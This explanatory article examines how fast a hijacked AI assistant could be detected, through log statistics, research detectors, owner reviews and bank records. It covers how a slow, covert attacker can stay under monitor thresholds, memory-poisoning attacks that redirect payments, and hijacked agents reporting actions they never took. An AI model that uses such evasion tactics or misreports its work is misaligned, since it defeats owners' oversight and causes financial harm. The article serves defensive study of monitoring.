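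## Can software spot the change in behaviour?

A hijacked assistant that answers the phone can reassure a worried customer, but it can't easily keep its actions out of other companies' records. The email provider logs the messages it sends, the bank logs its payments, and the company that runs the assistant can log each step it takes. Software can compare these records with the assistant's past behaviour every day, without relying on the assistant's account of what it did.

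### What the logs contain

Most of the useful signals are simple counts.

| Signal | What a hijack might add | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | Fraudulent requests to contacts | A busy week |
| New recipients | Mail to the hijacker or to new victims | Wedding invitations |
| Hours of activity | Work at times when the owner never asks for any | A trip abroad |
| New payees | The hijacker's bank account | A new supplier |
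| Files and messages opened | A search through old contracts | A tax return |
| Settings changed | A forwarding rule, a plug-in, an altered memory file | A tidy-up by the owner |

Working hours are probably the weakest of these for an assistant, because checking for urgent mail at three in the morning can be part of its normal work.

Google's study of stolen accounts shows how much the choice of signal matters. Bursztein and colleagues compared the mail from a sample of hijacked accounts on the suspected day of the hijack with the mail from the day before. The number of emails rose by only 25%, which could happen on any busy day, but the number of distinct recipients rose by 630%. The thieves sent few messages, no more than five in 65% of cases, but sent each one to a long list of people. Spam and phishing reports about the accounts' mail rose by 39%.

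Those thieves were in a hurry, but someone who controls an assistant for months doesn't need to write to everyone at once. Some hijacks would leave every count unchanged. If the owner asks the assistant to send a customer an invoice and it changes the bank details, the number of emails, the recipient and the hour are the same as they would have been without the hijack. To catch that, software has to compare the account number with the one on earlier invoices.

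### Adding up small differences

Suppose an assistant normally sends 20 emails a day and a hijacker makes it send two more each day. One day's count isn't enough to reveal the change. If the emails follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events with a steady average rate, the assistant would send 22 or more on over a third of ordinary days. The software therefore has to combine the counts from many days to detect the increase.

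In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for detecting this kind of change, now known as the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It gives each day a score, the logarithm of how many times more likely that day's count would be under a hijack than under normal use. The score is positive when the count looks more like a hijack and negative when it looks more like normal use. The software adds each score to a running total and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero, because otherwise a year of normal use could build up a large negative total and delay the alarm in a later hijack.

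For Poisson counts with a normal rate of *a* per day and a hijacked rate of *b*, a day with *n* events scores

n × ln(b/a) − (b − a)

Suppose the assistant normally writes to one new recipient a day, and the hijacker's two extra emails both go to new people. Then *a* is 1, *b* is 3, and the score is about 1.10n − 2. The table shows nine days of invented data, with the hijack starting on day 5.

| Day | New recipients | Score | Running total |
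|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | +1.30 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 4 | +2.39 | 3.69 |
| 7 | 2 | +0.20 | 3.89 |
| 8 | 3 | +1.30 | 5.18 |
| 9 | 5 | +3.49 | 8.68 |

With a threshold of 6.9, the alarm goes off on day 9, the fifth day of the hijack.

The threshold depends on how many false alarms people will put up with. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that a threshold of *h* guarantees an average of at least e^h days between false alarms. A threshold of ln(1,000), or about 6.9, is therefore enough to keep false alarms to an average of no more than one per 1,000 days.

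The typical delay follows from the same reasoning:

delay ≈ ln(false-alarm interval) ÷ information per day

The information per day is the average daily score after the hijack begins, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to text from a language model, explains the formula in terms of evidence, with each observation supplying a certain amount and the alarm requiring a fixed total. Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that Page's test comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when the false-alarm interval is long. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes this as the first theory of its kind.

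For Poisson counts, the information per day is b × ln(b/a) − (b − a). The table applies the formula to three changes, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 days.

| Change per day | Information per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 emails become 22 | 0.097 | 71 days |
| 20 emails become 25 | 0.579 | 12 days |
| 1 new recipient becomes 3 | 1.296 | 5 days |

The first and last rows can describe the same two emails. Software that counts all mail takes 71 days to detect them, and software that counts new recipients takes about five days. The middle row assumes that the 25% rise in Google's data lasted. The thieves in that data would have finished long before day 12, so counting emails would not have caught them in time.

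Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. Allowing only one per 10,000 days, or about 27 years, lengthens the delay from 71 days to 95.

These delays hold only if the software has the correct normal rate and counts vary no more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Real email is much less regular because of weekends, holidays and deadlines. If the daily swings were twice as large as predicted, each day would supply only about a quarter as much information, and the 71 days would become about nine months. Software can easily correct for weekends, but not for a deadline it has no record of.

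### A patient hijacker sends more

If the hijacker adds one email a day instead of two, the formula gives a delay of about 281 days before the alarm. Halving the rate cuts the information available to the detector each day to about a quarter, so the hijack lasts about four times as long and the hijacker sends about twice as many emails in total, 281 compared with 143.

These figures overstate the advantage of going slowly. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that Lorden's formula no longer holds when an attacker knows the false-alarm interval and makes the change fainter to suit it. More detailed formulas of the kind the paper analyses put the delays at about 97 days for one extra email a day and 37 days for two, or about 97 and 75 extra emails in total. The slower attacker still sends more before being detected,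 but about 30% more rather than twice as many.

There is also a limit to how slowly the hijacker should go. By the same detailed formulas, the total peaks at around 108 messages, at roughly one extra email every two days. Below that rate, one of the software's occasional false alarms is likely to go off before the evidence has built up. Even an alarm set off by chance exposes the hijack if somebody investigates properly. The limit disappears if whoever receives the alarm glances at the log, finds nothing obvious and dismisses it.

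Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. Against such an attacker, making false alarms ten times rarer also makes the hijack last about ten times as long. Making false alarms much rarer with little extra delay, as in the 10,000-day example, is possible only against an attacker who doesn't adjust.

None of this helps against a hijacker who needs just one message, because one message isn't enough to show a trend. A single changed invoice may be worth $50,000.

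### Nine hijacks per million users a day

In 2012 and 2013, Google found an average of about nine manual hijacks per million active users per day. Suppose a test catches 99% of them on the day they happen and wrongly flags 0.1% of other accounts each day. Among a million users, it would raise about nine true alarms a day and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

The examples above allow one false alarm per 1,000 days, a rate of 0.1% a day. For half of all alarms to be real, each account could have only one false alarm in about 111,000 days, or 300 years. By the formula, the test on new recipients would then take nine days instead of five, and the test on total emails would take 120 days instead of 71.

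Whether 1,000 false alarms a day is too many depends on who deals with them. If a security analyst needs half an hour for each, the provider has to pay for 500 hours of work a day per million users. If the software asks the owner instead, each owner gets an unnecessary question about every three years. Google does something similar when a login looks suspicious, asking for extra proof such as a code sent by text message. Bursztein and colleagues considered the annoyance justified.

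They also regarded the login check as a provider's best defence, and analysing behaviour inside the account as a last resort. By the time behaviour looks odd, the thief has already read the mail. They found behaviour hard to judge because legitimate users also search their inboxes, set up filters and change their passwords. With a hijacked assistant there is no suspicious login to check, so the provider would have to rely on behaviour from the start.

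Nobody knows how common hijacked assistants are. If they were 100 times as common as Google's manual hijacks, the same test would produce about 890 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so investigating each alarm would make much more sense.

### "Big Yellow Taxi"

A single alert on unusual mailbox access ended one of the most serious email thefts from the US government. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, Microsoft's name for a group linked to China, obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign access tokens. The key and a flaw in Microsoft's software let the group forge tokens for almost any mailbox on Microsoft's email service. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary.

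- 15 May 2023: the first known access to a victim's mailbox. The real start may be earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.
- 6 June: the group enters mailboxes at the Commerce Department.
- 13 June: it enters mailboxes at the State Department.
- 15 June: the State Department's security team notices anomalies in access to its mail.
- 16 June: a rule the team had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raises several alerts. The team contacts Microsoft the same day.
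- 19 June: the team confirms the intrusion.
- 23 June: Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that it is a victim too.
- 24 June: Microsoft invalidates the stolen key.

The operation ran for about a month before anyone noticed. The State Department took only two days to notice after the first access to its mailboxes, or three if the count stops at the alerts. The Commerce Department took 17 days and found out only because Microsoft told it. Microsoft had the widest view but had not detected the theft of its own key.

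The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of every time a person or program opened mail. The department's rules listed the applications that normally accessed each mailbox and flagged departures from that pattern. The Commerce Department had no such licence, and Microsoft couldn't supply the records afterwards because it had never collected them. Buying the log would not have been enough on its own. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department's team had spent three years learning what unusual access looked like.

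The team could easily have dismissed the alert, because the activity might have been normal and the same rule had raised false alarms before. But they rated it as moderate and investigated it.

A rule of this kind would probably miss a hijacked assistant. The State Department was looking for an application that didn't belong in a mailbox, but an assistant has its owner's approval and opens mail all day, so the log would look normal. Software would have to check which messages the assistant opened and flag, for instance, a purchasing assistant that had started reading about salaries.

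### Detectors that read the whole task

Newer detectors analyse the order of an assistant's actions as well as their number. To train one, researchers need many examples of hijacked behaviour, and few real ones are public. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) therefore had a language model write 12,536 artificial logs of email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 logs, the assistant obeys a hidden instruction. In another 1,500 it sees one and refuses, and 1,500 more contain harmless material that looks like an attack, such as a genuine security warning.

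A statistical model that counted simple signals, such as outside recipients and suspicious words, caught only 55.4% of the attacks in these logs. It caught 88% of those in which the agent served the attacker from the injection onwards, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent did one or two harmful things and then returned to its work.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, then trained a small neural network on the same collection. It reads each step of a task in context, including what the agent said it was doing, what it did and what came back. It also checks whether an action involves an address outside the owner's known contacts. On 1,722 logs with tasks it had not seen in training, the results were:

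| Type of log | Flagged as hijacked |
|---|---|
| Obeyed an injection | 763 of 775 (98.5%) |
| Ordinary | 8 of 525 (1.5%) |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | 6 of 204 (2.9%) |
| Saw an injection and refused | 0 of 218 |

Delays made detection harder. DriftNet caught 99.8% of the attacks in which the agent gave in completely, but only 93.2% of those in which it continued its task for a while before doing one harmful thing. These delayed attacks made up eight of its 12 misses. In 11 of the 12, the harmful action, such as freezing a card or moving an email, stayed inside the owner's systems, so there was no outside address to detect. Nine of the misses may be due more to the data than to the detector, because the logs contained no readable instruction at the point where the attack supposedly arrived.

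A false-alarm rate of 1.5% per task is high for daily use. An assistant that completes 20 tasks a day would set off a false alarm about every three days, and most owners would soon stop reading them. Keeping a running total of the flags (CUSUM) would help. If a hijack corrupts one task a day, an estimate from the CUSUM formula is that the alarm would come after about eight days, with one false alarm per 1,000 days. If it corrupts one task a week, the delay is three to eight months, depending on the approximation used.

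The logs are also short, at three to 11 steps, and each attack starts and finishes within a single log. In the purchasing example, the assistant read the hostile email nine days before it placed the order, so a log of that day's task might contain the order but not the injection.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn that the artificial logs have quirks. Logs that share an invented owner tend to fall into the same category, so looking up the owner alone gives the right answer 86.9% of the time. They also didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

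### From one test to another

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested how far such results carry over. They first reviewed eleven earlier evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None varied that share to test the effect of making attacks rare.

The researchers then trained several detectors on the AgentDrift logs. One had an AUROC of 0.879, which means it would rate a random hijacked log as more suspicious than a random clean one 87.9% of the time. When only 2% of logs were hijacked, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless but suspicious-looking logs moved the proportion of alarms that were real between 3.9% and 11.7%. A 2% hijacking rate is still very high by Google's standards. If nine logs in a million were hijacked, the same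 detector would raise roughly 28,000 false alarms for every true one.

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on logs from AgentDojo, a test environment in which real language models carry out tasks while injections try to divert them. None did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them was a reconstruction of DriftNet's design, since DriftNet's own code was unavailable. Some detectors had apparently learned features of the test, such as fixed attack phrases, instead of what a hijack looks like. This is a hard test because the two collections differ in their tools, their attacks and even their definition of a hijack, but a detector sold to the public would regularly face such differences.

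A more general method, Meta's AlignmentCheck monitor, did carry over. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's steps so far, and has the model judge whether the newest step pursues something the user never wanted. It had no training on either collection and scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But with an open-weight model as the judge, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real if 2% of logs recorded a hijacking. The method also needs a clear request to compare each step with. When an assistant runs alone overnight with an instruction to "deal with the post", many actions could plausibly serve the owner's goal.

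### Signals inside the model

Whoever runs the model can also look at its hidden states, the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained very simple classifiers on these numbers to tell whether the last thing an agent had read contained an injection. They tested eight open-weight models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi-K3). On tasks, attacks and instructions that were all absent from the training data, the classifiers' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979.

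The signal remained detectable despite attempts to defeat it. In one test, another language model repeatedly rewrote the injection until it hijacked the agent. The classifiers still scored at least 0.992 on the two models tested this way.

A classifier of this kind detects that the model has read an attack, but not whether the attack succeeded. An assistant that reads 40 outside messages a day may encounter several injections and refuse them all. An alarm for each would be accurate but of little use to an owner who wants to know whether the assistant has been hijacked. The classifier is more useful as a trigger for caution. When Dong and colleagues used it to insert a short warning into the model's reasoning, the share of successful attacks on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 34.6% to zero.

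Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, looked for signs that an agent was obeying an attacker. They ran 576 banking scenarios on nine open-weight models, and the attacks hijacked between 82% and 100% of the runs, depending on the model. The agents' written reasoning gave little warning; that of Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, showed any resistance in only about 6% of the hijacked cases. However, this model and the others examined were less certain in their choice of words than in normal runs. Zhu and colleagues blocked unauthorised actions by checking the agent's hidden states just before it acted, and report high accuracy across models. Dong and colleagues object that the dataset was fairly small and that the method doesn't distinguish reading an attack from obeying it.

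In both studies, the injection arrived during the task. A note planted weeks earlier reaches the model as part of its own memory, and these signals may be weaker or absent in that case. They may also be absent when the note contains a false fact, such as the wrong account number for a supplier. An assistant that pays that account is still trying to do what its owner asked, so a classifier may have no conflict to detect.

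Another obstacle is that a firm renting an assistant can't see the assistant's hidden states, and neither can the firm's bank. Dong and colleagues found a partial way round this by feeding logs from other models to the small Qwen3-8B and reading its hidden states instead. This worked about as well as reading the hidden states of the models that had produced the logs.

### Defining normal

Any method that compares an assistant's current behaviour with its past behaviour needs a stable baseline, but an assistant's normal behaviour keeps changing. It might write to 80 strangers in a week because its owner is planning a wedding, or start opening different files at new hours because its owner has taken a second job. People's habits change too, but usually gradually, whereas an assistant takes up a new kind of work in full on the day its owner asks.

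An assistant's behaviour may also change overnight when the company behind it replaces the model. The assistant may write longer emails, open more files for each task and use its tools in a different order, which looks very much like a hijack to the software. The software can relearn the baseline after each upgrade, but a slow test may then never finish. If upgrades come every two months and the running total restarts each time, a change that takes 71 days to detect will usually go undetected.

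A continuously updated baseline has a similar weakness. If the software defines normal as the average of the past 30 days, two extra emails a day will count as normal after a month. A hijack that began before monitoring started would be in the baseline from the beginning, as an early intruder would have been in Shah and colleagues' study of work accounts.

One remedy is to compare assistants with each other as well as with their own past. An upgrade changes thousands of assistants on the same day, while a hijack usually changes one. This wouldn't work against an outsider who hijacks thousands at once, but the provider should at least be suspicious of a mass change on a day when it didn't release an upgrade.

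Abbasi and colleagues found that their detectors worked well on new tasks but badly with new tools. Once fewer than about half of an agent's actions used tools seen in training, the ranking of the detectors reversed, and the one that had looked best became one of the worst. Hiding some of the tool names during training largely fixed this. But the detectors' alarm thresholds also stopped working when the tools changed, and an owner who installs a new plug-in is unlikely to retune a detector.

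Normal behaviour is much easier to define for an assistant with one narrow job. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PVDetector*, studied agents whose instructions limit them to a single purpose, such as answering questions about recipes. They measured how a model's hidden states differ between requests that break these limits and requests that respect them, using as few as 30 pairs of examples. Their detector missed fewer than 1% of attacks and added about a tenth of a second to each request. It works because a question about recycling is plainly outside a recipe agent's job. For a general assistant, a payment to a stranger could be a theft or a deposit on a holiday cottage, and the log may look the same either way.

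## Does the owner's own checking catch it?

Software often can't tell whether a payment to a stranger was a theft or a deposit on a holiday cottage, but the assistant's owner knows. An owner who closely checked everything the assistant did would probably catch most hijacks within a day or so, but would save little effort by using an assistant. In practice, owners check now and then, with varying care, so the delay depends on how often they check and how much they notice.

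### A simple model of reviews

Suppose the owner reviews the assistant's activity every T days, and each review catches a hijack with probability p. A hijack can begin at any point between two reviews, so the next review comes T/2 days later on average. The owner needs 1/p reviews on average to catch it, which means 1/p − 1 failures before the one that succeeds, and each failure adds T days. So

mean delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

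| Reviews | Chance that each one catches the hijack | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 10% | 66.5 days |
| Daily | 10% | 9.5 days |
| Weekly | 50% | 10.5 days |

By this formula, a careful look once a week is almost as good as a quick one every day. Some hijacks last much longer than the average, though. If the owner checks weekly and each check has a 10% chance of catching the hijack, half of all hijacks end within about 46 days, but 6% are still running after six months.

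The formula starts counting when a review could first find something. In the purchasing example, the planted note did nothing for nine days, so an owner who never opens the assistant's memory would have to add nine days to the formula's result.

A more serious problem is the assumption that each review has the same chance of catching a hijack, however many earlier reviews missed it. An owner who overlooks a changed account number this week will probably overlook it next week for the same reason. Suppose half of all hijacks have a 19% chance of being caught at each review, and the other half have a 1% chance. The average chance is still 10%, but the mean delay rises from 66.5 days to about a year. The hijacks that are easier to catch last 33 days on average, and the harder ones last nearly two years.

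### Why looking more often may not help

Moving from weekly to daily reviews cuts the mean delay from 66.5 days to 9.5 only if each review still has a 10% chance of catching the hijacking. Someone who spends 20 minutes on a review every Sunday is unlikely to do the same every evening. If each daily review gets a seventh of the attention and has a seventh of the chance of success, the mean delay is 69.5 days, slightly longer than with weekly reviews.

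A slow hijack also lowers p, because most reviews cover a period in which nothing bad happened. Suppose the assistant places one fraudulent order a month, and the owner has a 10% chance of noticing an order when reviewing it. A fraudulent order comes up in about one weekly review in four, or one daily review in 30. The formula gives a delay of almost 300 days for either schedule, because the owner sees each order once and needs ten orders on average to notice one. If the owner misses orders through inattention, going back over the past three months at each review would give more chances to notice them.

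### How closely owners watch

Most of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software developers. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they seem able to say no when they read something properly.

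Many users also avoid the permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched the permission system off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the system off. In August 2026 the company replaced the requests with an automated check by default on several plans.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of the same product. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent running in another window, but it doesn't work for an assistant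 that answers mail overnight, when the owner isn't watching.

Developers do much of their supervising before the work starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. An owner could use the same methods with an assistant, but a planted note takes effect after the owner has set the limits and agreed the plan, so the owner would have to catch it by watching or reviewing.

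People may also think they understand their agents better than they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports a survey in which 73% of software practitioners believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, but 62.6% expressed doubt about actions that agents claimed to be taking, so at least a third must have held both views. In the study's interviews, almost half the participants described their understanding as partial or nonexistent.

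There seem to be no comparable figures for people who use an assistant for email and payments. They probably check less often than developers do, because developers can read a log and are paid to check their work. But these owners have their own money at stake, which tends to make people more attentive.

### What people miss when they do look

To test whether people pay attention to permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

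Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Still, the testers were paid to work with the agent, they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was not subtle.

People do better when their task is to judge a finished piece of work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out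 of five.

Success rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

The order of the tasks also seems to have mattered. Participants caught a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. But if the pattern holds, an owner alarmed by a failure may go back to skimming within a couple of days, after seeing the assistant do other tasks correctly.

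In one encouraging result, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement. An owner with a hijacked assistant doesn't get the same feedback, because nobody tells them what they missed.

Success also varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The simple formula is too optimistic when success varies this much, because an owner facing a hard-to-spot hijack gains little from checking again.

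A better display doesn't always solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In one test, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed all three items, but the basket contained only two.

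In the final study, participants judged finished answers, half of which were wrong, using either the agent's ordinary log or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average rating from 3.6 to 4.8 out of seven.

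Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, had better results with a prototype display for personal agents such as OpenClaw. Twelve people reviewed three finished jobs that included risky actions, such as opening a network port or leaving a program running in the background. They identified an average of 2.1 out of five risky actions with a chat-style summary and a simple log, and 3.8 with the prototype, which showed each step, the files and services touched, the permissions used and the changes that remained afterwards.

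With the summary and log, participants tended to notice that the agent had installed software but to miss edited settings and background services, which are changes that could keep a hijack going. They may have done better with the new display partly because the researchers had designed it around the kinds of change they then asked about. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge whether an answer was right, which people can't determine from a tidy list of steps alone, whereas someone looking for an unexpected change mainly needs to see that it happened.

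The table shows the mean delay if an owner's weekly review had the same success rate as the participants in each test.

| What people had to catch | Share caught | Mean delay with weekly reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command, after 50 or more requests | 5% | 137 days |
| Dangerous command, all testers | 13.6% | 48 days |
| Hidden mistake in code | 39% | 14 days |
| Risky action, from a summary and simple log | 42% | 13 days |
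| Wrong answer from a web agent | 54% | 9 days |

None of these experiments involved a hijack that people had several weeks to find, so the delays are only a rough guide. The lower rows probably overstate how well an owner would do, because their participants had the job of finding faults and there were plenty to find. An owner whose assistant has behaved well for a hundred weeks expects to find nothing wrong in the next review. But unlike all these participants, owners are checking their own affairs, so a delivery to an address the firm has never used may stand out more than an obscure error in somebody else's code.

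### Asking the assistant what it did

An owner in a hurry may skip the log and ask the assistant for a summary of the week. That summary is unreliable if the assistant has been hijacked, because a hijacker who can change what the assistant does can usually change what it reports.

Even an honest agent's report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report contained four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in 11. A language model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the types of action in the log recovered about a fifth of them.

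A summary is supposed to be short, and few owners would want to read 59 lines about opened files. A summary is also more likely to mention a purchase than an opened file, so the chance that it would include a fraudulent order is probably higher than one in 11. But an assistant could easily leave the order out without being told to hide it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that when an agent departed from its stated plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the log. In one case the report stated that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run. An owner may therefore read a summary that describes the job as requested even though the assistant did something else along the way.

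An assistant with false facts in its memory can mislead its owner without concealing anything. If a planted note has replaced a supplier's bank details, and the owner asks whether the assistant has paid the supplier, it can honestly answer yes even though the money went to the wrong account.

Asking the assistant to report its actions can still help if the request is already in place when it reads the hostile email. In the MemGhost tests, such a request nearly always defeated the attack on OpenClaw, since the assistant's reply could mention the new memory. If the owner asks a week later, the assistant is already working from that memory, which may include instructions on how to answer the owner.

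The owner should ask the assistant a specific question rather than a general one. For example, the owner could ask for every payee whose bank details changed this month, with the message that prompted each change, and then compare that list with the bank's. The comparison is what makes this check useful, because the assistant can't alter the bank's record.

### The attacker's address as the default

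An experiment with cryptocurrency agents shows how requiring the owner's approval for each payment can fail, even though it seems safer than a weekly review because the owner sees the details before any money moves.

In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source system for building agents that can trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. The attacker messaged the agent on Discord, putting false instructions about transfers above an ordinary question. The agent answered only the question but stored the whole message in a memory that it also used on other platforms. When a different user later asked the agent on X to transfer cryptocurrency, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

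The researchers then built a benchmark with more than 150 tasks and 500 attack cases, and tried several defences. Requiring confirmation from the user didn't help much, according to d'Oleire Uquillas's article for Princeton's AI Lab, *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*. The agent asked for permission as it should, but offered the attacker's address as the default.

d’Oleire Uquillas gives no success rate for this defence, but it's easy to see why it would be weak. A user who has just asked for a transfer expects a confirmation request. The amount is right and the purpose is right. The only wrong detail is the address, which on Ethereum is a string of 42 characters that hardly anyone knows by heart. Blockchain transfers are also irreversible, so noticing the next day is too late.

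Asking the owner to confirm payments should work fairly well against a payment they never asked for, such as $5,000 to a stranger. But most owners couldn't recognise a supplier's bank account number. To notice that it has been changed, they have to compare it with a copy from somewhere else, or at least learn from the confirmation request that the number is new. If the assistant writes that request, a hijacker may be able to leave out that detail.

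### What the law expects of bank customers

Bank customers have long had to check records of what others did with their money, and US law penalises them if they don't. For cheques, the rule is section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted with some variations. Once the bank makes a statement available, the customer must examine it with reasonable promptness and promptly report any forged signature or altered cheque that the statement should have revealed.

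A bank customer who doesn't check for forged cheques and report them can lose the right to a refund for later forgeries by the same wrongdoer. This applies to cheques the bank paid in good faith after the customer had had a reasonable time to look, up to 30 days, but before the customer reported the problem. If the bank was careless too, the two share the loss. After a year, the customer loses the claim even if the bank was careless.

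Suppose a bookkeeper forges a $1,000 cheque on the 15th of every month from January to May. The first statement arrives on 31 January, and the owner reports the forgeries on 1 June. If the owner had the full 30 days to check the statement and report, they ended in early March, so the owner bears the loss on the March, April and May cheques. The bank normally has to refund the January and February cheques, unless it can prove that the owner's silence caused it a loss on those.

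Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments, gives consumers 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an unauthorised transfer on it. Consumers who miss the deadline can be liable for unauthorised transfers made between the deadline and their report, if the bank shows that reporting on time would have prevented them. For a lost or stolen card, liability is at most $50 if the consumer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and can reach $500 if the consumer takes longer.

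These rules make sense because the customer is often the only one who knows which payments are genuine, but they depend on customers being fairly attentive. With monthly statements, an owner who has a 50% chance of spotting a repeated fraud on each statement takes 45 days on average to notice it, and one with a 10% chance takes 285. If statements arrive on days 0, 30 and 60 of the Regulation E period, the first owner has a 12.5% chance of missing the fraud on all three, and the second has a 73% chance.

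It is unclear how far Regulation E would protect the owner of a hijacked assistant. Under the regulation, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A bank might argue that this exception also covers an assistant, and the owner might reply that an outsider obtained the access by fraud.

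Regulation E covers only consumers, so the small firm in the purchasing example couldn't use it. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs a firm's wire transfers. If the bank and the firm agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually bears the loss. A hijacked assistant that has the firm's credentials might well pass that procedure.

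A bank statement has clear advantages over the assistant's own summary for finding a hijack, because the bank writes it and it lists every payment. If the assistant has paid both a thief and the real supplier, the owner can see the extra payment. But a statement won't reveal copied files or a cancelled contract, and it may show a familiar payee's name beside a payment that went to the wrong account.

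Regular checks of the books can also be slow to catch fraud. In the fraud examiners' data, even the frauds that account reconciliation exposed had been running for a median of eight months.

Victims of identity theft often find out much sooner, but checking monthly statements can't be the main reason. Most victims in the six-country survey thought they had discovered the misuse within a week, before many would have received a statement. In the official US survey, more victims were first alerted by a warning from a financial institution than by a fraudulent charge.

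How quickly fraud is noticed therefore depends largely on whether the bank's warning reaches the customer. A hijacked assistant that handles the mail can archive an emailed warning along with the statement. An owner who opens the bank's app on a phone that the assistant can't control will still see both.

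## How could an assistant be built so that a hijack shows sooner?

An owner who checks the bank's app on a separate phone isn't the only one who can catch a hijack. Monitoring software may raise an alarm first, or an unpaid supplier may call. If each of these has a constant chance of exposing the hijack on any given day, and they work independently, their daily rates add:

combined mean delay = 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

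where a, b and c are the mean delays for the software, the owner's reviews and the counterparties on their own. The table combines the delays from the earlier examples.

| Ways of noticing | Mean delay of each alone | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Software counting all mail, weekly review, counterparties | 71, 66.5 and 40 days | about 18 days |
| The same, but the assistant suppresses complaints | 71 and 66.5 days | about 34 days |
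| Software counting new recipients, daily review, counterparties | 5.3, 9.5 and 40 days | about 3 days |

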